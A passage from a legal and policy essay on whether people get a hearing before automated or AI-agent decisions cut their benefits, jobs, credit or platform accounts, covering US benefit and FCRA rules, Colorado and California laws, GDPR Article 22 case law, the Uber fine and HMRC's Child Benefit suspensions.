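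This is a reasonable place to draw the line, because an agency is a very good source for what it paid out but a poor one for whether somebody could spend the money in a joint account. An agent's designer could sort data sources the same way, by what each one recorded directly. But even a payment record can end up attached to the wrong person, which is a good reason to keep the notice.

### Asking before cutting Medicaid or food aid

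Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, has its own federal rule, 42 CFR 435.952. States check applicants' and members' income electronically, but they may not deny or end coverage based on those data unless they have first sought more information from the person and given proper notice and hearing rights.

The regulation also limits when states can ask for more information. Two income figures count as "reasonably compatible" if both are above the eligibility limit, or if neither is. If the limit is $1,800 a month and a woman reports $1,500 but the wage database shows $1,700, she qualifies on either figure, so the state should not ask her for pay stubs. If the database shows $2,100, the state has to seek an explanation, which may be a written statement or may involve documents. An agent could apply this test without judging whether she is honest, and would question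 people only about differences that could affect their eligibility.

Under 7 CFR 273.12, states must follow up some of the unclear information they receive about SNAP households between regular eligibility reviews. Information is "unclear" if nobody has verified it, or if the state needs to know more before it can act. For example, a hiring database might show that a father has started a job, but not his hours or whether he still lives with the family. The state must follow up if the information is less than 60 days old and the household would have had to report it, or if it significantly conflicts with what the state relied on when it last approved the household. The state sends a request for contact, which must say what the household needs to clarify, allow at least ten days for a reply and explain what will happen without one.

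The age limit would be worth copying. An agent that can search years of records in seconds will nearly always find something to ask about, and a family could spend much of its time answering.

The regulation's weak point is the word "unclear", because the state can skip the request and send a notice of adverse action when it considers a change clear and verified. An agent that reads too much into an employer's record will classify unclear cases as clear, and those families won't get the request the regulation intended for them. Anyone checking such an agent should therefore look at the cases where it sent no request as well as the letters it sent.

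The newest of these procedures is in the 2025 federal law that also introduced the SNAP error penalties. By 1 January 2027, states must generally require many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work, training or similar activity, unless an exemption applies. States are supposed to use data they already have where they can. If a state cannot verify that someone complies, it must send them a notice and give them 30 days from receiving it to show that they do or that the requirement doesn't apply to them. People already enrolled keep their coverage during those 30 days. Before removing anyone, the state must also check whether they qualify for Medicaid on some other basis and offer a hearing.

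This procedure applies when data is missing, while most of the other benefit rules apply when there is a conflict. A self-employed cleaner may work 120 hours a month and not appear in any payroll database. An agent that treats the empty search result as evidence that she doesn't work is making a bad inference, and the notice lets her correct it. The notice helps her only if it includes what the state searched and what kind of proof the state will accept from someone without an employer.

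The matching Act, the Medicaid data rule and the work requirement all protect applicants as well as people already receiving benefits. American and German courts have been reluctant to extend their general rules on hearings to applicants. Legislators evidently found it workable to protect them, at least where the reason for a refusal comes from a data source and not from the application form.

### The background report an employer buys

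The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, describes the steps an employer has to follow:

1. Tell the applicant in writing that it may obtain a report, and get written permission.
2. Before rejecting the applicant because of anything in the report, send a copy of it with a summary of their rights.
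3. Wait a reasonable time.
4. If it goes ahead with the rejection, send a final notice.

The final notice names the reporting company and explains that the applicant can dispute the report's accuracy. Lenders who refuse credit because of a report need only send a notice after the decision, while employers must also send one beforehand.

The second step is a good model for an agent because the applicant sees the evidence. If the report attributes another man's burglary conviction to him, he will probably notice at once. The rest of the procedure is weaker. The employer doesn't have to say which entry concerned it, invite a reply or consider one. The statute doesn't specify how long the employer must wait, and many employers allow five business days. The reporting company generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and the employer doesn't have to hold the job open until the investigation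 ends. Someone else may therefore have started the job by the time the applicant proves that the conviction isn't his.

The rules also make an exception for suspected misconduct. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a current employee can normally dismiss the employee first and provide a summary of the findings afterwards. The worry about warning a suspect is understandable during the investigation, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold the summary until after the dismissal.

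### Is a match score a consumer report?

The FCRA covers reports from outside companies, so an employer that reads its own applications owes no such notice. AI screening tools fall between these two cases, and a lawsuit against Eightfold AI may settle how the law treats them. According to Fortune (2026), Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Erin Kistler and another job applicant sued the company in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and the case has since moved to federal court.

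The complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that Eightfold gathers social media profiles, location data and online activity to build profiles of applicants, who may never have heard of the company. National Law Review reports that the tool scores each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint says the tool also labels people, for instance as a "team player" or an "introvert", before any human reads the application. The applicants say that these profiles, scores and labels amount to a consumer report, and that they had no meaningful chance to review or dispute it before employers used it.

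Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) sets out three conditions the applicants must meet to win. Eightfold must be a consumer reporting agency, meaning a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply reports to others. What it supplies must be a consumer report. And employers must use it for an employment purpose, which looks like the easiest condition to show. The law firm Jones Walker points out that it would be enough that Eightfold compiled the reports without following the procedures, so the applicants don't need to prove that the score was biased or wrong. Willful violations carry damages of $100 to $1,000 each.

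Eightfold denies that it is a reporting agency. In its motion to dismiss, as summarized in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it said that employers build its software into their own hiring systems and that the software analyses information the applicants provided. In a further brief in July, it said that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026.

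The parties disagree about what data the tool uses, and this affects whether the applicant needs to see it. If the tool only compares a CV with a job description, it does roughly what a recruiter would do, and the applicant already knows what is in the CV. If it adds a profile from elsewhere, the applicant needs to see that profile for the same reason as the man with somebody else's burglary on his record. Eightfold's defence may also create a legal risk for the company. The more a vendor presents its software as part of the employer's own process, the more the vendor resembles the employer's agent. In *Mobley*, the discrimination case against Workday, the judge accepted that a screening company could be sued on that basis.

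Even if the applicants won, not everyone would get a useful hearing. An employer would have to send the report to each person it planned to reject because of it, who could then correct a wrong job title or degree. It is much less clear how anyone would dispute a score of 2.5 unless the report also showed which facts had lowered it.

### Colorado: an explanation within thirty days

Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and a judge stayed its enforcement in April 2026, as Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports. The governor signed a narrower replacement in May. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

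The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. The operator must tell people before using it, but a prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough. Nobody has to tell an applicant what the system found before acting on the finding.

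If the decision goes against someone, the operator has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language and explain the technology's part in it. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data, and can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and must look at the available relevant primary evidence, without defaulting to the system's output.

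These are decent standards for a reviewer, but they help less when a person's file is accurate and incomplete. If an applicant's CV shows a two-year gap because she was caring for a parent, she has nothing to correct, and the Act doesn't specify whether she can submit new evidence for the review. The Act also excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correction.

The Act's definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, including identity verification. The wording is loose enough that a bank might rely on it when an agent flags and closes a customer's account. If courts read it that way, a customer accused of fraud would have fewer rights than one refused an ordinary loan, even though the accusation is more damaging.

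Until 2030, the attorney general must usually send a business a notice of violation and give it 60 days to fix the violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

The attorney general's department published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The department had offered only to focus its enforcement at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw's complaint that the rules arrive only weeks before they take effect is fair, though operators have known the main duties since May.

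### California: a choice before, an appeal after

California's rules come from its consumer privacy law, so they apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds and don't cover public benefits. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. A business must give notice when or before it collects the personal information it plans to process. The notice must describe the kinds of information that affect the result, what the system produces and how the business uses that output. The business must also let people either opt out in favour of another process or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

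People opt out before the decision, when the system has not yet found anything for them to answer, so they are only choosing between procedures. Someone with an unusual work history might sensibly opt out because she expects software to misread it, but she would have no particular reason to do so over an error in her record that she has never seen. A business doesn't have to offer even this opt-out for a hiring tool it uses solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

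The rules also apply only where software substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. That gives businesses a good reason to employ competent reviewers. But a recruiter can meet these conditions by carefully studying the score and the applicant's CV for ten minutes, and still reject her without asking about the gap.

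## What GDPR Article 22 gives the affected person, and at what point

California's rules stop applying once a competent employee makes the decision, and EU law has a similar limit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how companies and public bodies use personal data since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts the decisions they may leave entirely to software, and is the closest thing EU law has to a general right to be heard by a private company. It matters to rejected job applicants and suspended drivers, who get little help from the case law on public authorities.

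*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when they assessed a person's behaviour. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea to other decisions. The GDPR then added explicit references to profiling, the automated evaluation of characteristics such as a person's reliability, health or finances.

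### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies only to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit has legal effects. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives two examples of decisions with similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting decisions made without any human intervention. Article 22 therefore covers an agent that rejects CVs on its own, but normally not one that decides which support ticket to answer first.

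Most disputes are about the word "solely". In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, issued guidelines on how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data, so someone who approves whatever the software recommends doesn't count.

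The Working Party read Article 22(1) as a prohibition that binds operators whether or not anyone objects, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2023. The article's wording, a "right not to be subject to" these decisions, could suggest that people have to object first.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An operator may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Saving money on staff doesn't make automation necessary for the contract, but the Working Party accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to produce a shortlist. Consent is a doubtful basis in hiring, because an applicant who must accept automated screening to be considered has little choice.

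Under Article 22(3), operators that rely on a contract or on consent must protect the person with suitable measures, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". If a statute authorises the decision, it must provide the safeguards, and the Court of Justice has said that these must include the same rights. If no exception applies, the automated decision is unlawful even if the operator listens carefully to the person.

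### Before the decision or after it

Article 22(3) doesn't specify when the person may express their point of view. Suppose a phone company's AI agent is about to refuse a customer a contract because a database shows an unpaid bill of €300, which belonged to her former flatmate. If the company has to hear her first, she can explain this and get the contract. If later review is enough, she goes without one until somebody reads her complaint.

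The text offers some support for an earlier hearing. People can already contest a decision after a refusal, so a separate right to express a view would add little if it also began only then. The 1995 directive supports this argument because its example of a safeguard for contract decisions was arrangements for people to put their point of view, with no mention of contesting the decision. Recital 71 also lists the point of view before the right to an explanation of "the decision reached after such assessment". This order can be read as a sequence in which a human intervenes, hears the person, decides and then explains. That reading is a weak basis for a duty, though, because the "assessment" could just as well be the automated one.

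A better argument for hearing the person before the decision is that Article 22(3) requires "suitable" measures to protect them. A right to complain next week does little to protect someone whose income stops today, so a measure that is suitable for a loan application may not be suitable for a suspension. The rights listed in Article 22(3) are also only a minimum.

On the other side, the list of rights in Article 22(3) suggests that the right to express a point of view applies after the decision. It sits between the right to human intervention, which sounds like a response to something the software has already done, and the right to contest the decision, which requires a decision to exist. It would be odd if the right between them applied at an earlier stage without the text saying so. EU legislators could also have expressly required a hearing before the decision, as Article 41 of the Charter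 does for adverse measures by EU institutions.

The Working Party's guidelines support the same conclusion. Under the guidelines, a reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. The Working Party also suggests giving people a link to an appeals process when the operator delivers the automated decision, so the regulators probably did not expect the operator to have heard from them already.

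Another argument for later review is that if an operator had to consider everybody's answer before deciding, few decisions could be fully automated, and the exceptions would be pointless. This argument, like Germany's exemption for automatic equipment, is much harder to justify now that an agent can read the customer's message about her flatmate and check the name on the bill.

### Dun & Bradstreet and an explanation people can answer

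The Court of Justice of the EU has come closest to addressing the timing in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator refused a woman, CK, a mobile contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached this result. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score and other information it supplied indicated that her credit was very good, contradicting what the operator had relied on.

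The judges held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't use either. The judgment suggests it may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. In the example of the flatmate's bill, the company could write that it would have accepted the customer if not for the €300 debt, and she would know what to dispute. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

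The explanation exists mainly so that people can use their rights under Article 22(3). The judges reasoned that these rights can't fully protect people unless they understand the reasons for a decision before they express a view on it or contest it. The judges described a right to express a point of view "on that decision", which implies that the decision comes first.

This wording favours later review but doesn't settle the matter, because the Austrian court had asked what an explanation must contain, and nobody had asked whether CK should have heard from the company before the refusal. Still, an operator that gives people a clear explanation and a competent human review after the decision probably meets the minimum in Article 22(3) as courts now read it. The risk is higher where the decision causes immediate harm, since a court could find that a later safeguard isn't suitable.

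Review after the decision can also come very late. People usually have to request the explanation, and the operator normally has a month to reply. In CK's case, an Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company hadn't given her an adequate explanation, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that ruling.

An operator can avoid most of this uncertainty by having the agent propose the refusal, send the person the reasons, and wait for a reply before the refusal takes effect, so that the person can respond while the result can still change.

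### SCHUFA and the step that counts as the decision

An operator that wants to hear someone before the decision has to know which step counts as the decision. *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, arose after a lender refused a woman a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions, much as Workday argues that employers do.

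The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The referring German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges also reasoned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA, the credit agency that calculated the score, would owe no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't provide one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

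Under the ruling, the decision happens earlier than many operators would place it, and possibly at a different company. This makes a hearing harder to arrange, because a credit bureau may never communicate with the person it scores, and the bank that talks to her can't correct the score.

It isn't clear how heavily a company must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it, and the Court set no percentage. A bank that refuses 97% of people below a threshold almost certainly draws strongly on the score, but a recruiter who reads it alongside the CV and an interview report may not. The supplier of the score might not know whether its customers draw strongly on it, because that depends on how they behave. Suppliers would be sensible to require customers to report how often they depart from the scores.

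### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers, mostly from the UK, wanted an explanation of how the companies' systems had affected them. Uber had deactivated some of the drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It argued that humans had made these decisions, because specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

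On appeal, however, the judges treated the deactivations as automated decisions that Uber had to explain, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was much more than a symbolic act. In the Ola case, they took the same view of the company's fraud-probability scores, the earnings profiles it used to allocate rides, and its automatic deductions from drivers' pay.

In these judgments, the company had to prove that its human review was real, which matters to anyone who relies on such review. An operator whose log records only that an employee clicked "approve" at 14:32 will have trouble proving this. The operator would need to show what the employee read, what they could change and how often they disagreed with the software.

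The drivers had sued for information, however, and won it. The judgments gave them a better basis for disputing the fraud allegations, well after they had lost their accounts. The judgments didn't establish that Uber should have asked drivers for their side beforehand.

### The €824,990,000 fine

A separate complaint from France led to the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme, representing 171 Uber drivers, complained in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

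The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which concern incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The regulator found that this violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

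The French authority says no human intervened in these decisions. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, says Uber deactivated drivers without warning or human involvement. "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income," she said.

The fraud cases show most clearly what Uber could have learned by asking the driver. Its systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Location data can establish that a car left the shortest route, but it is much worse at showing why, for example that the passenger wanted to stop at a pharmacy.

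Uber disputes important parts of this account. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it didn't make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. It also said its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber also says it abandoned the practices years ago, and the European Data Protection Board's summary confirms that the violations have stopped.

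Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because so few drivers were affected, citing the 126 it deactivated across Europe over low ratings in 2021. That count covers only one of the five years and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator also set the fine as a share of Uber's turnover, about 1.85% of its worldwide revenue in 2025, and the GDPR allows up to 4%. A penalty of this size may still be too high for conduct that ended years ago, and the courts may reduce it.

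Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The appeal will probably depend partly on evidence of what Uber's staff did before an account was permanently closed. The Amsterdam judges found that kind of evidence lacking in 2023. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

Verdier's complaint about the lack of warning comes close to the principle of hearing the other side. But the violations in the European Data Protection Board's summary are that Uber automated the decisions and did not tell drivers it had. If competent employees had reviewed each trip and confirmed each suspension, Uber would probably have avoided the first finding without asking any driver about the detour.

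### How a signature takes the decision outside Article 22

The word "solely" in Article 22(1) concerns who or what made the decision, not whose evidence the decision-maker had. Once a human makes a real decision, Article 22(1) no longer applies, and neither does the right in Article 22(3) to express a point of view.

Article 22 therefore does not apply, and neither do California's rules, if a recruiter carefully considers the agent's recommendation and rejects an applicant without asking about her two-year gap. If the agent had rejected her on its own, she could have insisted that someone listen to her explanation, so the better review leaves her with fewer rights under Article 22.

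It would be a stretch to read the guidelines as requiring the recruiter to interview every applicant. Under the guidelines, the recruiter should look thoroughly at the relevant data, but information from the affected person is mentioned in describing what happens after that person asks for a review. One could still make the attractive argument that the recruiter hasn't considered "all the relevant data" without the applicant's account, and a court might accept it in a bad enough case.

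There is a reasonable case for limiting Article 22 to decisions made without human involvement. Legislators were worried that a machine would process people without anybody noticing that something was odd, whereas a human reviewer can notice and call the person affected. But reviewers can also decide not to call, and staff working from an incomplete file can suspend the wrong person just as software can. Article 22 does not address these errors when a human makes the decision.

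The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person formally make the decision. If a bank employee decides on each loan but almost always follows the score, the score may itself be the automated decision. The ruling helps affected people least where reviewers are independent and conscientious, because those reviewers don't draw strongly on the software's output.

The rest of the GDPR still protects people in these cases. They can ask for a copy of their data, and Article 16 lets them have incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. The applicant could use it to put her caring responsibilities on the file. But she would have to know about the problem and act before the recruiter does, and Article 16 doesn't require the employer to wait for her. The regulation also requires operators to use data fairly and keep it accurate. A regulator can rely on these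 duties in serious cases, but they don't specify a question that operators must ask the person or a deadline for asking it.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. Its version dropped the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions and listed the only circumstances in which operators could make them. It also specified that the contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

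AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the Commission for moving away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The first of these changes is probably smaller than it sounds. A rule that allows automated decisions only in listed circumstances still prohibits them elsewhere, and the Court of Justice already reads Article 22 this way. The change to the contract exception could have more effect. At present, a company whose staff could easily decide a loan application has to explain why automation is necessary. Without that requirement, automated systems could lawfully refuse more people, who would then depend on the safeguards in Article 22(3), so the timing of those safeguards would matter more.

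Member states were less willing to change the article's structure. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop those changes. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a later draft dated 22 June, restored the wording about a right not to be subject to these decisions. Its recitals kept the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision even if a human could take it. The draft also kept the rights to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision, but didn't specify when the person can express that view.

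Governments were due to agree on a position at the end of June. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by a Czech industry body, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The governments agreed on 21 October, as Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, and were then ready to negotiate with the European Parliament, but Parliament hasn't settled its own position. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 update from the Swedish employers' confederation, says talks in Parliament have paused because of a split within the EPP, the largest political group. The existing Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

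### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. As Rijo explains, British operators may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. A lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract.

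Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, and operators must consider how far profiling produced the result. This puts much of the European guidance into the statute. The government can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

Under the safeguards in Article 22C, operators must give people information about significant automated decisions taken about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. British lawyers use "make representations" to describe submitting something to an authority before it decides, as Brockie was invited to do before the Parole Board ruled on his release. But the representations in Article 22C are about decisions the operator has already taken, so the wording fits later review better than a prior hearing.

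This leaves a British company fairly free to refuse someone and hear their side afterwards. A public body has less freedom, because Article 22C doesn't remove its common-law duty to act fairly. If a council's AI agent wrongly accused a tenant of fraud, the tenant could rely on that duty as well as on her data protection rights.

### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, even when a human makes the final decision. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to "the decision taken", and Article 86 gives the person no opportunity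 to respond before or after it. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring also excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank customer may get no explanation of a fraud flag under Article 86.

It isn't clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act originally scheduled it for 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a May 2026 text that delayed certain duties for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the simplification measures in June. It can be argued that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a separate chapter from the main high-risk duties. If someone demanded an explanation today, the operator would probably respond that Article 86 depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

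For drivers and couriers, the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, even where Article 22 of the GDPR would allow automation. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. These duties also cover decisions that software only supported, so the platform can't avoid them by adding a human reviewer. Workers can request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision was wrong, the platform must correct it or, where that's no longer possible, pay compensation.

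Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and IO+ reported in August that they were still doing so. Even when fully implemented, the directive contains no general duty to hear the worker before a decision. An employee could suspend a driver on Monday morning over a suspicious detour, send him the reasons that afternoon, and learn two weeks later that he had gone to a pharmacy.

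## What asking first changes in errors and in acceptance

A platform that suspends a driver and reads his explanation two weeks later has asked too late. In the autumn of 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, also acted before asking. It stopped Child Benefit for nearly 24,000 families because travel records suggested they had moved abroad, then wrote to ask for proof that they hadn't. Public auditors have since counted how the cases ended, so there are good figures for how often the suspicion was wrong.

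About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which in 2026-27 pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. After a claim for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child is 16, so it relies on parents to report a move, and some don't. HMRC estimates that fraud and error accounted for £270 million of Child Benefit spending in 2024-25, or about 2%.

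### The pilot also stopped payments first

HMRC tested the travel data in 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). It sent the Home Office, the British interior ministry, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office also warned HMRC that this data couldn't establish where anyone lived. Airlines supply the data before departure, so it includes people who never boarded, and the trial didn't cover ferries or trains.

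Before contacting anyone, experienced compliance officers checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, for evidence that the claimant was still working in Britain. They found such evidence in 527 of 4,183 matches and dropped those cases. HMRC immediately suspended payments in the other 3,656 cases and asked for proof of residence. It eventually found 61% of these claimants ineligible.

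HMRC was pleased with the 61% result, since its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error in about half of cases, and took it as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments at once. But the pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families. Before expanding the scheme, HMRC described the effect on such families as a "small additional administrational burden", which covers the paperwork but not the missing income.

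### What changed in August 2025

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff again for the full rollout, but they weren't available in time. It used temporary staff instead, decided that the payroll check needed too much judgement for them, and moved the check to the end of the process. A parent with an unbroken run of British payslips could now lose the benefit before anyone looked for the payslips.

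HMRC also lengthened the form from 14 questions in the pilot to 73 for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, because some of them might have kept their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. HMRC believes most of the families received the long version, which it had never tested. Staff agreed both changes at a workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing the risks.

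Another change was accidental. The Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of the twelve months used in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some of the absences HMRC asked about had ended before the child was born.

HMRC stopped Eve Craven's child benefit about 18 months after she took her son to New York for five days, because it had no record of her return, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy and came home through Dublin, crossing a land border without passport checks. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that another mother never left, because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate.

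HMRC gave these people decent notice in one respect. It told the Belfast mother the date and destination of her flight and that it had no record of her return, so she could see at once what had gone wrong. But it told her after the money had stopped, and she couldn't clear the matter up by explaining about Dublin, because HMRC wanted three months of bank statements, a letter from her child's school and hospital records.

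### Which errors only the family could correct

The National Audit Office compared the pilot and the rollout by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those it dropped after a payroll check. The figures are from April 2026.

| Outcome | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
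| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC therefore stopped payments to 14,156 families whom it later cleared, 59% of the total. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, the statement accompanying the audit, gives a figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants, but this excludes families HMRC cleared from payroll records, who had also lost their payments. HMRC told MPs in January 2026 that it had reinstated over 70% of the claims, and the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) repeats this figure. HMRC lowered it to about 60% in March.

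In the most recent count, HMRC's chief executive wrote to the Treasury Committee that by late July HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found 14,400 of the families eligible and 9,300 ineligible (Marks, 2026).

Agent designers can learn from comparing the two groups of cleared families. In 5,327 cases, HMRC already held the missing fact in its own payroll system and didn't need to ask anyone. In the other 8,829, it mostly relied on what the family told it, though HMRC said it couldn't completely separate the two groups (The Detail, *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*). A better search of its own records would have prevented about three-eighths of the wrongful suspensions. Preventing the rest required asking the family, because payroll records don't cover parents who are self-employed or live on benefits, and no government database records a seizure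 at a departure gate.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. From late October HMRC let families confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof, and some people who had emigrated may have benefited. HMRC's late payroll check was also less thorough than the one in the pilot. If the true share of ineligible claimants, excluding the payroll cases, was 61%, as in the pilot, then HMRC wrongly cleared roughly 2,000 people and still wrongly suspended about 12,000 families.

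HMRC's count of ineligible claimants is also uncertain, because HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who didn't reply and so counted people it never heard from. The count rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, after the extended deadlines had passed, which suggests that many of the 9,600 had not answered. Most of these findings may well be correct, since a family that has emigrated is unlikely to answer a letter sent to its old address, but a missing reply is weaker evidence than a family's admission that it has moved.

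The flag was nearly worthless for one group. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 families in Northern Ireland and found that 744 (90%) were eligible. An agent that questioned each family before acting would still bother nine eligible families for every ineligible one it found. When flagged families keep turning out to be eligible, the operator should fix the flag. HMRC has since stopped opening enquiries on Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland.

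### Staff took every suspension decision

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end anyone's entitlement. Staff made each suspension by hand, following guidance and considering other circumstances. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) quotes an earlier letter in which Marks told MPs that no automated decisions ended entitlement.

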